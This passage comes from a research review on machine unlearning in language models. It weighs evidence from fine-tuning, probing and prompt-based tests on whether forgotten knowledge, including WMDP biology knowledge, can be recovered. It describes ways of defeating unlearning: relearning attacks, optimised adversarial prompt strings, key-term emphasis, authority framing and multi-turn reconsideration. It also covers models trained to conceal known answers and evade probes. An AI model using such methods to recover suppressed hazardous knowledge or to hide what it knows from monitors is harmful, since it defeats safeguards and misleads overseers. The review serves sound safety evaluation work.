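The same-form questions restored far more names than the on-topic questions with each of three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, the same-form questions restored names within a few steps, while the on-topic questions restored none even after many. This is surprising because only the on-topic examples contain the missing names, and they even link them to the right birthplaces.

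Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to unlearning suppressing stock phrases more than the names that follow them. Most of a TOFU answer is a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in", and only the last few words are the name. Unlearning suppresses the phrase more because it recurs across the forget set. Fine-tuning on other authors makes the phrase likely again, and the model then completes it with the name. This resembles the account of "Anthony" and "Mark", with a sentence pattern in place of the first name.

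If that is right, varying the wording of the forget set should make unlearning more robust. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions before gradient ascent, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to prevent any of the names from returning. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to retain, with a combined score of 0.31 on the retain set, compared with 0.16 for the original wording.

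This could help explain why the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment did not return. They unlearned each fact in several wordings, which should have made the stock phrases less important. But it does not explain why pretrained facts came back under the same treatment. Sentence form probably does not fully explain the results of other studies either. On the WMDP questions, BLUR's most and least relevant texts differ little in form, scoring 0.22 and 0.18 on Yoon and colleagues' own measure, which runs from 0 to 1. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studied variants of representation misdirection, found that a few examples related to the forgotten subject fully restored knowledge of it, while unrelated examples did not.

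### Forgetting that training can and cannot reverse

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) examine when training can restore unlearned knowledge. They classify a model's forgetting by whether it is catastrophic, meaning the model also loses what it should have kept, and whether it is reversible, meaning brief fine-tuning nearly restores the model's performance on the forget set. Debate experiments need a judge whose forgetting is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

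After a single round of unlearning, the language model Yi-6B had usually lost part of its accuracy on the forget set and little of its other ability. Fine-tuning on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers then made 100 consecutive unlearning requests, each covering more material from a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. With plain gradient ascent and moderately large training steps, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Fine-tuning restored both, to 80.0% and 65.0%. With steps six times as large, both scores fell to zero, and fine-tuning raised them to only about 2%.

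Accuracy scores were little help in predicting which collapse fine-tuning could reverse, but internal activations were more useful. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average activations had moved from the original model's, along the two directions in which the original activations varied most. The distance was about 12 for the reversible collapse and about 133 for the other.

They also tried to restore a version of Yi-6B without retraining it, after its forget-set accuracy had dropped from 78.9% to zero. They reworded the questions, added text designed to get round a model's restrictions, supplied five examples from the forget set, and stored the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, but fine-tuning raised it to 78.2%.

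Prompts failed to revive this model's knowledge, but the model had lost its general abilities along with the forget set and could not have followed a debate. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a debate, which also reaches the judge only as text, could revive the knowledge of an unlearned judge that still reads and reasons well.

The collapse also makes the fine-tuning results harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on different amounts of three kinds of text. The table gives accuracy on the forget set.

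| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Accuracy reached 65.7% after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which cannot have taught the model the forgotten abstracts. Some of that accuracy must come from hidden knowledge of the forget set, general ability to predict scientific prose and code, or both. The comparison here is with the original model, but a model that had never seen the forget set would also predict parts of it correctly. Without that model's score, we can't tell how much of the recovery comes from each source.

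In one set of experiments, forgetting was selective and seemed irreversible. Xu and colleagues used a method that changes only the most influential weights, and accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 55.9% on the retain set. Fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9%. In a more aggressive run, fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. They found the same pattern in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B.

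They call the unlearning "seemingly" irreversible. In this test they fine-tuned only on the retain set or unrelated text, whereas in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The model also lost about 10 to 14 points on the retain set, a considerable loss for a judge that is supposed to reason as well as before. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested its own method more severely by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts, and little came back beyond the facts supplied. Easy recovery is therefore common among the standard methods but not inevitable.

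### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that many relearning results cannot show whether a model recovered old knowledge or learned something new. Their first piece of evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about the benchmark's invented authors. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly.

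If this had been an unlearned model, a researcher might have taken the gain for hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues attribute it to accidental patterns in the benchmark. The right options might share some feature of style, or the model might have become better at multiple-choice questions. In TOFU, the answer to one question can also hint at the answer to another, because the set has ten questions for each author, and learning that someone writes in Arabic makes some birthplaces more likely. A rise in accuracy on held-out questions is not enough to show hidden knowledge unless a model without the knowledge does not improve in the same way.

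Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, applied unlearning methods to a model that had never learned the facts in question, and then trained it on such facts. During training, a score for how readily it reproduced the answers rose from 0.11 to 0.33 when the unlearning method was NPO, and from 0.03 to 0.26 when it was RMU. Scores would rise in the same way in a model with hidden knowledge, but this model had none to recover.

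The second part of Feng and colleagues' case concerns a prompt from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Łucki, Wei and colleagues used an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that, when placed before the WMDP biology questions, raised an RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. Since the prompt left the weights unchanged, this looked like proof that the knowledge was still in them.

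Feng and colleagues point out that the string itself might contain the answers. The model's vocabulary has nearly 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The test has just under 1,300 questions. Writing down one of four options takes 2 bits, so giving the right answer to 55% of them takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string can hold all of that. The second figure is too high because it counts the full 2 bits for answers that guessing would get right anyway. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, an accuracy of 53.9% on this test corresponds to only about 350 bits of mutual information.

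This calculation shows that the string could have carried the answers, but not that it did. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six questions, which contain almost no information about the other 1,267. But the search also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which knew the answers, so information could have entered the string that way.

Feng and colleagues tested the possibility on another model, Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a copy on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, used seven of those questions to optimise a string on that copy, and then gave the string to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that prompts can inject knowledge, but the string may instead have made the ordinary model better at using what it already knew, or at answering in this format. Either way, the result of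 Łucki and colleagues' prompt search is hard to interpret.

Feng and colleagues' third concern is that results depend on the format of the test. The same optimised string that produced 53.9% on multiple choice gave only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. After fine-tuning, accuracy returned to the original level when the researchers looked at which option letter the model rated most likely, but often not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially in models unlearned with NPO. Fine-tuning needed fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning material. Hu and colleagues had also found that they could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

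For most uses of unlearning, this makes it unclear how much knowledge has returned. But in a debate experiment, the judge just chooses between two given answers, so knowledge that shows up only in multiple choice could still change its verdicts.

Feng and colleagues recommend two principles. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, and researchers should report how much it could have added. *Downstream task awareness* means testing the model in the ways people will use it. For a judge, that would include choosing between two options after reading arguments, as well as answering questions directly.

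Fine-tuning can also mislead by repairing a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr 7B model, unlearned with gradient ascent, whose accuracy on the forgotten subjects rose by 16.5 points after fine-tuning. Its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, because the unlearning had broken the model and fine-tuning partly fixed it. A broken model scores near chance on everything, so evaluators have to compare the rise on the forgotten subject with the rise elsewhere.

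### Recoveries that teaching cannot explain

The objection defeats the simplest kind of relearning result, in which researchers fine-tune a model on the forget set and report that its score on the forget set went up. The increase may well be recovery, but any capable model would improve after training on the answers. Unusually fast improvement is suggestive, though a model that never had the knowledge can also learn quickly. *BLADE* (2026) still tests its unlearning method this way. Such a test can be useful for comparing methods or as a worst case, but it cannot establish what was in the weights beforehand.

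Deeb and Roger's result for pretrained knowledge holds up much better. The training questions do not contain the test answers, and the original model receives the same training, so the comparison accounts for improved test technique. It lacks a control version of Llama 3 that never learned the real facts. The birthdays dataset partly fills that role for the Years dataset, because both ask for a year with four options. A model ignorant of the birthdays reached only 31.2% after training, and it should have scored higher if the format gave away the answers. The MMLU and WMDP questions have no such check, and some of the recovery could come from regularities like those Feng and colleagues found in TOFU. The regularities would have to be very strong to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

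Among specific unlearning methods, the case against RMU is the strongest. The original Zephyr model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions, and the unlearned model scored 29.9%. Łucki and colleagues report that fine-tuning the unlearned model on five examples raised its score to 62.4%. Feng and colleagues, discussing these figures, describe the examples as coming from the retain set, but the original table lists them under the forget set. The difference matters because text from the forget set might teach the model a few answers. Łucki and colleagues also tried ten examples from the retain set, which has no overlap with the forget set, and accuracy still reached 61.6%, recovering 92% of what unlearning had removed.

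The fine-tuning could not have taught the model the answers to several hundred questions, because it used only ten passages on other topics. It also wasn't repairing a broken model, since the model had lost only a point on MMLU. The result fits the earlier evidence that RMU works largely by adding noise, which should take very little training to turn off. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found the same weakness in Zephyr unlearned with RMU, whose accuracy rose by about 28 points from near chance. In *Beyond Forgetting*, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity material restored knowledge of biology, and fine-tuning on the biology material restored knowledge of cybersecurity, although neither subject seems likely to teach the other.

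The evidence is weaker for NPO. Fine-tuning on the same ten examples raised accuracy from 29.5% to 52.7%, which leaves about a third of the loss unrecovered. NPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, so some of the gain may come from repairing general damage rather than recovering the targeted knowledge. Feng and colleagues also found that NPO's recovery depended heavily on how they scored the answers. Some knowledge clearly stayed in the model, but how much is uncertain.

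The regularities that Feng and colleagues found in TOFU also don't undermine Yoon and colleagues' experiment with author names. Those regularities helped a model choose among four options, but they would not help it write "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in full after training on questions about other people, and Yoon and colleagues counted only exact matches. The same applies to "Anthony" and "Mark", where the comparison with gibberish gives an idea of how much training on any text would restore.

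Hu and colleagues' results on WMDP are less secure. They had the model answer in its own words after fine-tuning on general articles, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. With gradient difference, the average score was 5.9 for the original Zephyr model, 1.1 after unlearning and 5.2 after fine-tuning. The unlearned models often wrote near-gibberish, and relevant answers scored higher, so a model that had only recovered its fluency would also have improved.

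Newer work has started to account for these concerns in its tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) retrains models on T, using Deeb and Roger's Years dataset and WMDP. It compares methods at equal levels of forgetting by their accuracy on held-out questions after retraining. The gain in accuracy alone can mislead, because a model that starts lower has more to regain. Adding the paper's own technique lowered post-retraining accuracy on both datasets compared, but did not fully prevent recovery.

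A debate would change only what the model reads, and none of these experiments tests that alone. Feng and colleagues regard fine-tuning as an upper limit on what other recovery methods can achieve, because it can change the weights directly. A judge that regains knowledge after fine-tuning may therefore still behave as if it lacked that knowledge throughout a debate. Whether it does depends on how easily the knowledge can be recovered and whether the debaters' arguments can elicit it.

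## Knowledge found by probing the model's internal states

Probing examines the activations that a question produces in a model's layers. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't change the model's weights before the test. If researchers can read the right answer from those activations while the model outputs a wrong one, that suggests the model has knowledge its output doesn't show.

### How a probe works and what to compare it with

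A probe is a small model trained to read information from another model's activations. The usual kind is a linear classifier, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes its accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information is. For the question about the WHO's founding, a linear probe would calculate

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer after the model has read the question and a candidate year. The probe multiplies each number in h by a matching weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b. Researchers adjust w and b on some of the questions until right answers score higher than wrong ones, then test the probe on the rest. They usually repeat this at every layer.

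A probe is trained on correct answers, so it may learn to solve the task on its own. The best check is to train the same probe on a model that never learned the material. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) did this with image classifiers that had unlearned one class of pictures. All the unlearned models in the table scored 0% on that class, as did the model that had never seen it. The table shows how often a linear probe on the last layer's activations still identified the class in two standard image datasets.

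| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Never trained on the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term | 67.1% | 67.2% |

As the second row shows, a network that has learned to tell other objects apart produces activations that also separate a class it has never seen, so 67% is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge. Only the random-label result on CIFAR-10 is well above what the probe finds in a model that never saw the class.

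Training runs vary, so it may not be enough to compare an unlearned model with a single model trained without the forget set. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, retrained ten image models without the forget set and checked whether unlearned models fell outside the range of the ten. They treat a result outside the range as a sign of incomplete forgetting, but say a result inside it does not prove that forgetting is complete.

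The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) therefore compares probes with classifiers given only the text. In ordinary text generation, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat the probes.

### Why probes found so little after RMU

RMU's developers trained linear probes to pick the right option on WMDP questions, and the probes recovered almost no knowledge. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) got the same result with Zephyr 7B in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. Such a result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because light fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. Łucki and colleagues also raised accuracy on the biology questions to 54.6% by intervening inside the unlearned model, without using the original model.

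This is probably because a probe reads activations, while most of a model's knowledge is in its weights. RMU's noise enters at an early layer, so the later layers no longer receive anything resembling a question about the WHO and never add the year to the activations. A probe therefore can't find the year, even if the later layers' weights still link the WHO to 1948.

Probe results also depend on the prompt. In Jang and colleagues' tests of an unlearning method called erasure of language memory (ELM), probes found much more knowledge in the unlearned model when irrelevant filler text came before the question. A debate transcript is very different from a bare question, so probe results for one may not hold for the other.

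*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys. Its probe uses the model's activations at the end of each answer option. For each question the model knows, the probe subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction. On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises.

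When Dingeto trained Gemma 2 9B to hide answers it knew, the probe still identified them with 85% accuracy. After RMU, the probe's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% accuracy on questions the model had never known. In Zephyr 7B, accuracy fell from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO, which Dingeto calls a partial drop.

Dingeto treats a fall in probe results to the level of unknown questions as evidence that the knowledge is gone. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if fine-tuning might. This definition is useful for debates because debaters cannot change the judge's weights, but nobody can try every prompt to confirm that a model meets it.

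### Reading whole answers from the hidden layers

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (September 2026) trained probes to write out the answer, which is a broader test of what activations contain than choosing among options. One question was in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but a probe on a layer near the end of the model gave the correct year, 2005. After SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the model answered 2000 and the probe again gave 2005.

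A language model's output stage multiplies the last layer's activations by a large matrix, which gives every possible next token a score. For each layer, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a copy of this stage to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the remaining 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | Material | What the probe had to write |
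|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2 1B | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | An answer that implies the correct one |
| MUSE-News | Llama 2 7B | 100 news articles and 100 questions about news | The rest of the article, or the key words of the answer |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr 7B | Benchmark questions without their options | A free answer, graded by a language model |

On TOFU, almost every unlearning method left more recoverable information in the hidden layers than in the model's answers. On MUSE-News, probes recovered substantial article text even from models that reproduced almost none of it. On WMDP, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO lowered the answers' grades to near the bottom of the scale, but probes still recovered a good deal of information.

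RMU reduced accuracy the most on the ordinary multiple-choice test, to 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO. However, the new probes recovered substantially more knowledge from the RMU model than from the other two. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that a method can lower multiple-choice accuracy by disturbing the ranking of a few option letters at a single position. The activations may still contain enough information to write out the answer.

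They argue that most methods hide information by making the output stage insensitive to it. Suppose the activations encode the WHO's founding year along some direction v. The output stage calculates

token scores = W · h + b

where W is the matrix and h is now the last layer's activations. If a step along v adds 5 to the score of every token, "1948" and "1949" might go from 3 each to 8 each. Their probabilities stay equal, because these depend only on differences between scores. A probe with a different matrix could give the two years different scores and so read the answer.

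Reisizadeh and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the noise in the activations, that

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

The left side is the information that the next token Z carries about the answer's meaning S, given the preceding text C. The term ε measures how unevenly a step along v changes the token scores, and Var(μ) measures how far apart different answers lie along v. If ε = 0, the next token adds no information about S, however much the activations contain.

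The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, but the experiments do not measure ε in the unlearned models. A probe on an earlier layer also bypasses the later layers, so the model could lose the answer there instead of at the output stage.

A more serious problem is that the experiments lack the control that mattered so much with images. The copied output stage has about 131 million trainable parameters in Llama 2 7B, and it trains on most of the forget set. Some TOFU answers hint at others, so that training could help the probe predict the answers it hasn't seen. A control would be easy to make, because any model that never trained on the invented authors would do. On the news articles, any fluent continuation will share some words with the real one, so a probe can score above zero without recovering memorized text.

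The unlearned models also revealed more in their ordinary answers than the paper's title suggests. On the news questions, NPO only reduced the score for recalling key words from 63.7 to 41.3 out of 100, so some of what the probes found was still visible in those answers. The study makes a good case that multiple-choice probes can miss information, but it doesn't show how much of the recovered text was hidden knowledge, because it had no comparison with a model that had never learned the material.

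Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to defeat the probes. After brief fine-tuning on some of the forget set, their method scored 26.8 for verbatim recall of the news articles, compared with 39.5 for the next best method. On TOFU, their method and NPO both scored 20.4 after fine-tuning. Success against the probes would be weaker evidence than these fine-tuning results, because a model can learn to evade a probe. Dingeto trained a model that kept its ability to answer while the probe's accuracy fell to the level of unknown questions.

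### Do scattered activations predict recovery?

A test that predicts whether knowledge can return would take less work than trying to recover it. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues propose such a test, based on replacing names. They replace the names in a question about Harry Potter with invented ones, so that "Hogwarts" becomes "Crystal Academy". They then subtract the model's activations for the altered question from those for the original. This should cancel out the shared wording and leave what the model associates with the real names.

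They sort the questions into ten batches, average the differences within each batch and scale each average to length 1. Calling these averages d₁ to d₁₀, one of their main measures is

scatter = average of ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² over all pairs of batches

The scatter is 0 if all the batches point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles to one another. If a model knows a subject, questions about it should shift the activations in a consistent direction, so the scatter should be low.

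In all ten models tested, scatter was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, whom no model knew. In Llama 2 7B, it was 0.80 for Harry Potter and 1.54 for the invented authors. The size of the effect is unclear. The main analysis reports a gap of 18.9 standard deviations, but a check on nine models, also with ten batches, found a gap of 0.74, which was not statistically significant. Familiarity may not be the only cause of the gap, because the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions come from a set covering 200 unrelated authors, who might scatter even in a model that knew them all.

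Peleg and colleagues then unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models. They compared gradient ascent, NPO with and without a term protecting other text, RMU, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer retained text to forgotten text. They used four tests to measure the remaining knowledge. The table shows rank correlations between geometric indicators and success at recovery, on a scale from −1 to 1.

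| Recovery test | Indicator | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Scatter between batches | −0.51 |
| Computer-optimised text added to the question | Spread of the raw activations | +0.45 |
| Steering the activations towards the subject | Spread of the name differences | +0.48 |
| Detecting forgotten text from its probability | None significant | – |

Greater scatter went with less recovery from examples in the prompt, but greater spread went with more recovery from optimised text and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model needs one coherent direction to answer from examples, while the other two methods can use many directions. Among runs that met their standard for successful unlearning, only the correlation with recovery from in-prompt examples was both significant and stable when they left out individual runs.

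That test is also the closest to a debate, but there was little recovery to predict. Across the unlearned models, five examples changed accuracy on 25 questions by between −12 and +8 points, so the largest gain was two more correct answers. All the eight-point gains were on Shakespeare, which already had the lowest scatter of the three subjects before unlearning. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between subjects rather than the effects of unlearning.

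The comparison provides little evidence about RMU, because RMU barely changed two of the three models. On Harry Potter, Llama 2's scatter was 0.507 before RMU and 0.509 afterwards, and its answers overlapped with the correct ones as much as before. Gradient ascent reduced that overlap to zero in every case, but scatter on Star Wars rose from 0.53 to 0.80 in Llama 3 and fell from 0.56 to 0.42 in Qwen2.5. An experimenter could not use scatter alone to tell whether a judge was ignorant.

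### Information a judge has but does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that a probe and a model's output stage can give different results because they read the activations along different directions. Partway through training, the activations of the language model Pythia 6.9B already encoded whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's output did not yet reflect this.

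Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3 0.6B, a small model. When asked whether conclusions followed from given premises, it answered "yes" for all 1,200, though half were invalid. A linear probe scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every valid conclusion ranks above every invalid one. Counting words shared with the premises scored only 0.76. Ranking conclusions by the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" gave 0.89, so most of the information had reached the output stage. But "yes" always scored higher than "no", so the information never changed the answer.

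Four worked examples in the prompt removed most of that bias, and accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. This model had not unlearned anything, but a similar change could occur in an unlearned judge. If the judge's activations contain the right answer but its verdict doesn't reflect it, the hidden knowledge does not affect the measured uplift. A debate changes the prompt a great deal, and such a change can cause the verdict to reflect that knowledge.

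To show that a model uses information, researchers must change that information and see whether the answer changes. When Dingeto added the direction associated with recognition to a wrong option's activations, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This shows that the direction can influence an ordinary model's choice, but not that an unlearned judge relies on the information a probe can read from its internal states.

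A probe that finds nothing does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto could read concealed answers with 85% accuracy at layer 24 of 43, but hardly at all in the earliest and latest layers. Reading the first token of each option instead of the last reduced accuracy to 53%. A probe run on the question alone also cannot detect an answer that appears in the judge's activations only after a debater mentions something related, such as Concorde.

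## Knowledge that returns through wording, context and reasoning

Debaters can give a judge only text, so hidden knowledge can return during a debate only through reactivation, where something in the prompt brings it back. A debate transcript is a long prompt about the subject the experimenter wanted the judge to forget.

### Supplying knowledge and reactivating it

A judge that answers correctly after reading a text may have learned the answer from that text. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a prompt can give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. In their example, a model has unlearned what a tiger is but still knows about cats, stripes and size, which it also needs to reason about zebras and other animals. Once someone explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers. A model trained from scratch without any mention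 of tigers could do the same.

The argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. It is a warning to developers who hope that unlearning will stop a model from using dangerous knowledge. In a debate, however, the judge is meant to gain knowledge this way, by learning from the debaters.

Deeb and Roger consider the real world, where the WHO was founded in 1948, and an imaginary one, where it was founded in 1949. Comparing them helps separate context that supplies an answer from context that prompts a model to recall it. An encyclopedia entry giving the year would differ between the two worlds, so it can supply the answer. A remark that the WHO marks its founding every 7 April would be the same in both. If that remark leads unlearned models to choose 1948 in the real world and 1949 in the imaginary one, the year must have come from their weights.

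Some experiments cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model coached an unlearned model on programming over several rounds of dialogue. The unlearned model's scores rose but stayed below the original model's, especially when it had unlearned 30% to 50% of the material. The set-up resembles a debate, but the coach's explanations could also have taught a model that had never known the subject.

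### Changed wording and format

In June 2025, Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions. They reworded the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed the technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front. Irrelevant text gives a cleaner test of residual knowledge because it cannot supply an answer.

Erasure of language memory (ELM) was the method that failed to keep knowledge suppressed. The original Zephyr 7B model scored 66.5%. The ELM version averaged about 30% over the reworded questions, but it scored 57.3% with one kind of filler text. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the ELM version with this filler reached about 78% of the original model's accuracy.

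Rewording made little difference for the other seven methods. Models unlearned with RMU and two less common methods kept most of their general ability. Models unlearned with the remaining four, which included gradient difference, had lost general ability, and Jang and colleagues suggest that this damage may partly explain why rewording did not help them.

RMU's result also needs some care. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies consisted of one of the four option letters, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues gave every other reply the chance score of 25%. The overall figure is then

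0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

This matches the roughly 30% they report. The model may have given usable replies mainly to easier questions, so we can't assume it would have scored 40% on the rest. Across the methods, accuracy scored by the option letter a model gave the highest probability correlated strongly with accuracy scored by its written reply, so bad formatting probably did not hide much knowledge in general. But a low closed-book score can partly reflect unusable replies, and a debate might change how often a judge gives a usable one.

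### Emphasis on key terms

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined which words in a question lead a model to its answer. They removed one token at a time and calculated

contribution = log-probability of the answer with the full question − log-probability of the answer without that token

averaged over the tokens of the answer. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key terms. One question asks what pay rise nurses and other health staff in Scotland accepted from April 2023. The original model answered 6.5%, relying on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, the model answered 7% and no longer relied on those words.

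The same pattern appeared in a set of questions about recent news. The unlearned models still relied on roughly the original key terms in 69.6% of the questions they answered correctly, but in only 35.4% of those they had forgotten. On WMDP, the difference was much smaller, 24.3% versus 18.0%.

The researchers then added a short instruction that drew attention to the original key terms. The table shows the share of forgotten answers that returned and includes, for comparison, a method that samples several replies to the unchanged question.

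| Material | Repeated sampling, average of six methods | Key terms, average of six methods | Key terms, RMU only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 33.8% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Harry Potter | 15.3% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% | 63.4% |

The added terms came from the question itself, so they could carry far less information about the answer than the optimised string whose capacity Feng and colleagues calculated. But the researchers tried several combinations of terms on each question. If a single success counted as recovery, guessing could explain much of the WMDP figure, since three independent guesses among four options include the right one 58% of the time. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the news and Harry Potter results, because those questions weren't multiple-choice.

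In a 2026 retest by Qian and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original study, the effect varied widely between models and unlearning methods. After gradient ascent, emphasis restored 51.9% of forgotten single facts in Llama 3.1 8B, 8.6% in Qwen3 14B and 95.0% in Qwen3 32B, though gradient ascent had lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by only 17.6%. After RMU, the figures for the same models were 59.2%, 35.5% and 28.9%. No single recovery rate would therefore apply to a judge made with a different model or method.

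Debaters bring in related people, objects and events that the question doesn't name, such as Concorde. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested the effect of such additions with questions about Harry Potter and United States senators. They rewrote the questions to name more things closely linked to the subject, while still asking for the same fact.

The effect of adding names to a question depended on the unlearning method. When the model had been trained to continue text about the subject with generic phrases, the extra names raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69%. When it had been trained by gradient ascent with a term that protects other text, they lowered the share from 13% to 4%. Removing names from questions that had many lowered the share from 74% to 12% with the first method and raised it from 37% to 62% with the second.

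Shah and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because generic phrases leave the links between facts intact, whereas gradient ascent does most damage to facts that share many links. Alternatively, the new names may have provided hints. The 69% average is higher than the 55.5% that Llama 2 13B scored on the senator questions before unlearning, although the mix of questions differed. The experiment had no comparison model that never knew the subject, so it cannot show how much of the increase was reactivation.

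Persuasive framing also raised recall. When the person asking claimed some official standing, recall of Harry Potter facts after gradient ascent rose by about 16 or 17 points in all four models tested, and recall on the senator questions rose by 5 to 17 points. The official-sounding versions also tended to name more linked people and places, so they too may have contained hints.

### Earlier turns in a conversation

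*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the published test closest to a debate transcript. In one part, Pan and Wang asked an unlearned model a WMDP biology question, then asked it to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B and its accuracy on MMLU.

| Version of the model | First answer | After reconsidering | General knowledge |
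|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 24.8% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 27.7% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 55.2% |

A request to reconsider contains no biology, so the gains must come from the models' weights, which makes them unusually clear evidence of reactivation. Their relevance to debate is limited, though, because an experimenter would reject either model as a judge. Gradient ascent and NPO had damaged the models so badly that they also scored near chance on general knowledge (last column).

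The low first scores may also come from models repeating one letter. Three of the unlearned models, one based on Llama and two on Zephyr, scored exactly 24.90% on their first answers, which would happen if each of them gave the same letter every time. A request to reconsider could then work by breaking that pattern, much as worked examples did for the small Qwen model that answered "yes" to everything. The effect did not appear in every model, as Zephyr unlearned with plain NPO went only from 24.7% to 25.1%.

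Telling a model that its first answer was wrong rules out one option. Pan and Wang allowed for this by removing the rejected option and comparing the second answer with a one-in-three guess. Llama's second answer was correct 60% of the time after NPO and 37% of the time, close to chance, after RMU.

In another part of the study, a simulated user asked a series of questions, corrected the wrong answers, and then asked a final biology question. The NPO version of Llama's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.3% after a conversation of multiple-choice biology questions, and to 31.8% after one about sociology. Practice at answering explains some of this, since the original model also gained 6.6 points from the biology conversation. But the original model gained only 1.7 points from the sociology conversation, and sociology questions cannot have taught the unlearned model biology.

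The RMU model's accuracy again did not recover, and it fell slightly after the biology conversations. Those conversations also cut its general knowledge score from 55.2% to 23.0%, while conversations about sociology did not cause a similar drop. The model's failure to recover is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. These results fit the earlier account that text on the forgotten subject triggers noise in the RMU model. A long conversation on that subject may trigger enough noise to disrupt all the answers that follow.

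### Forgotten and retained material in one prompt

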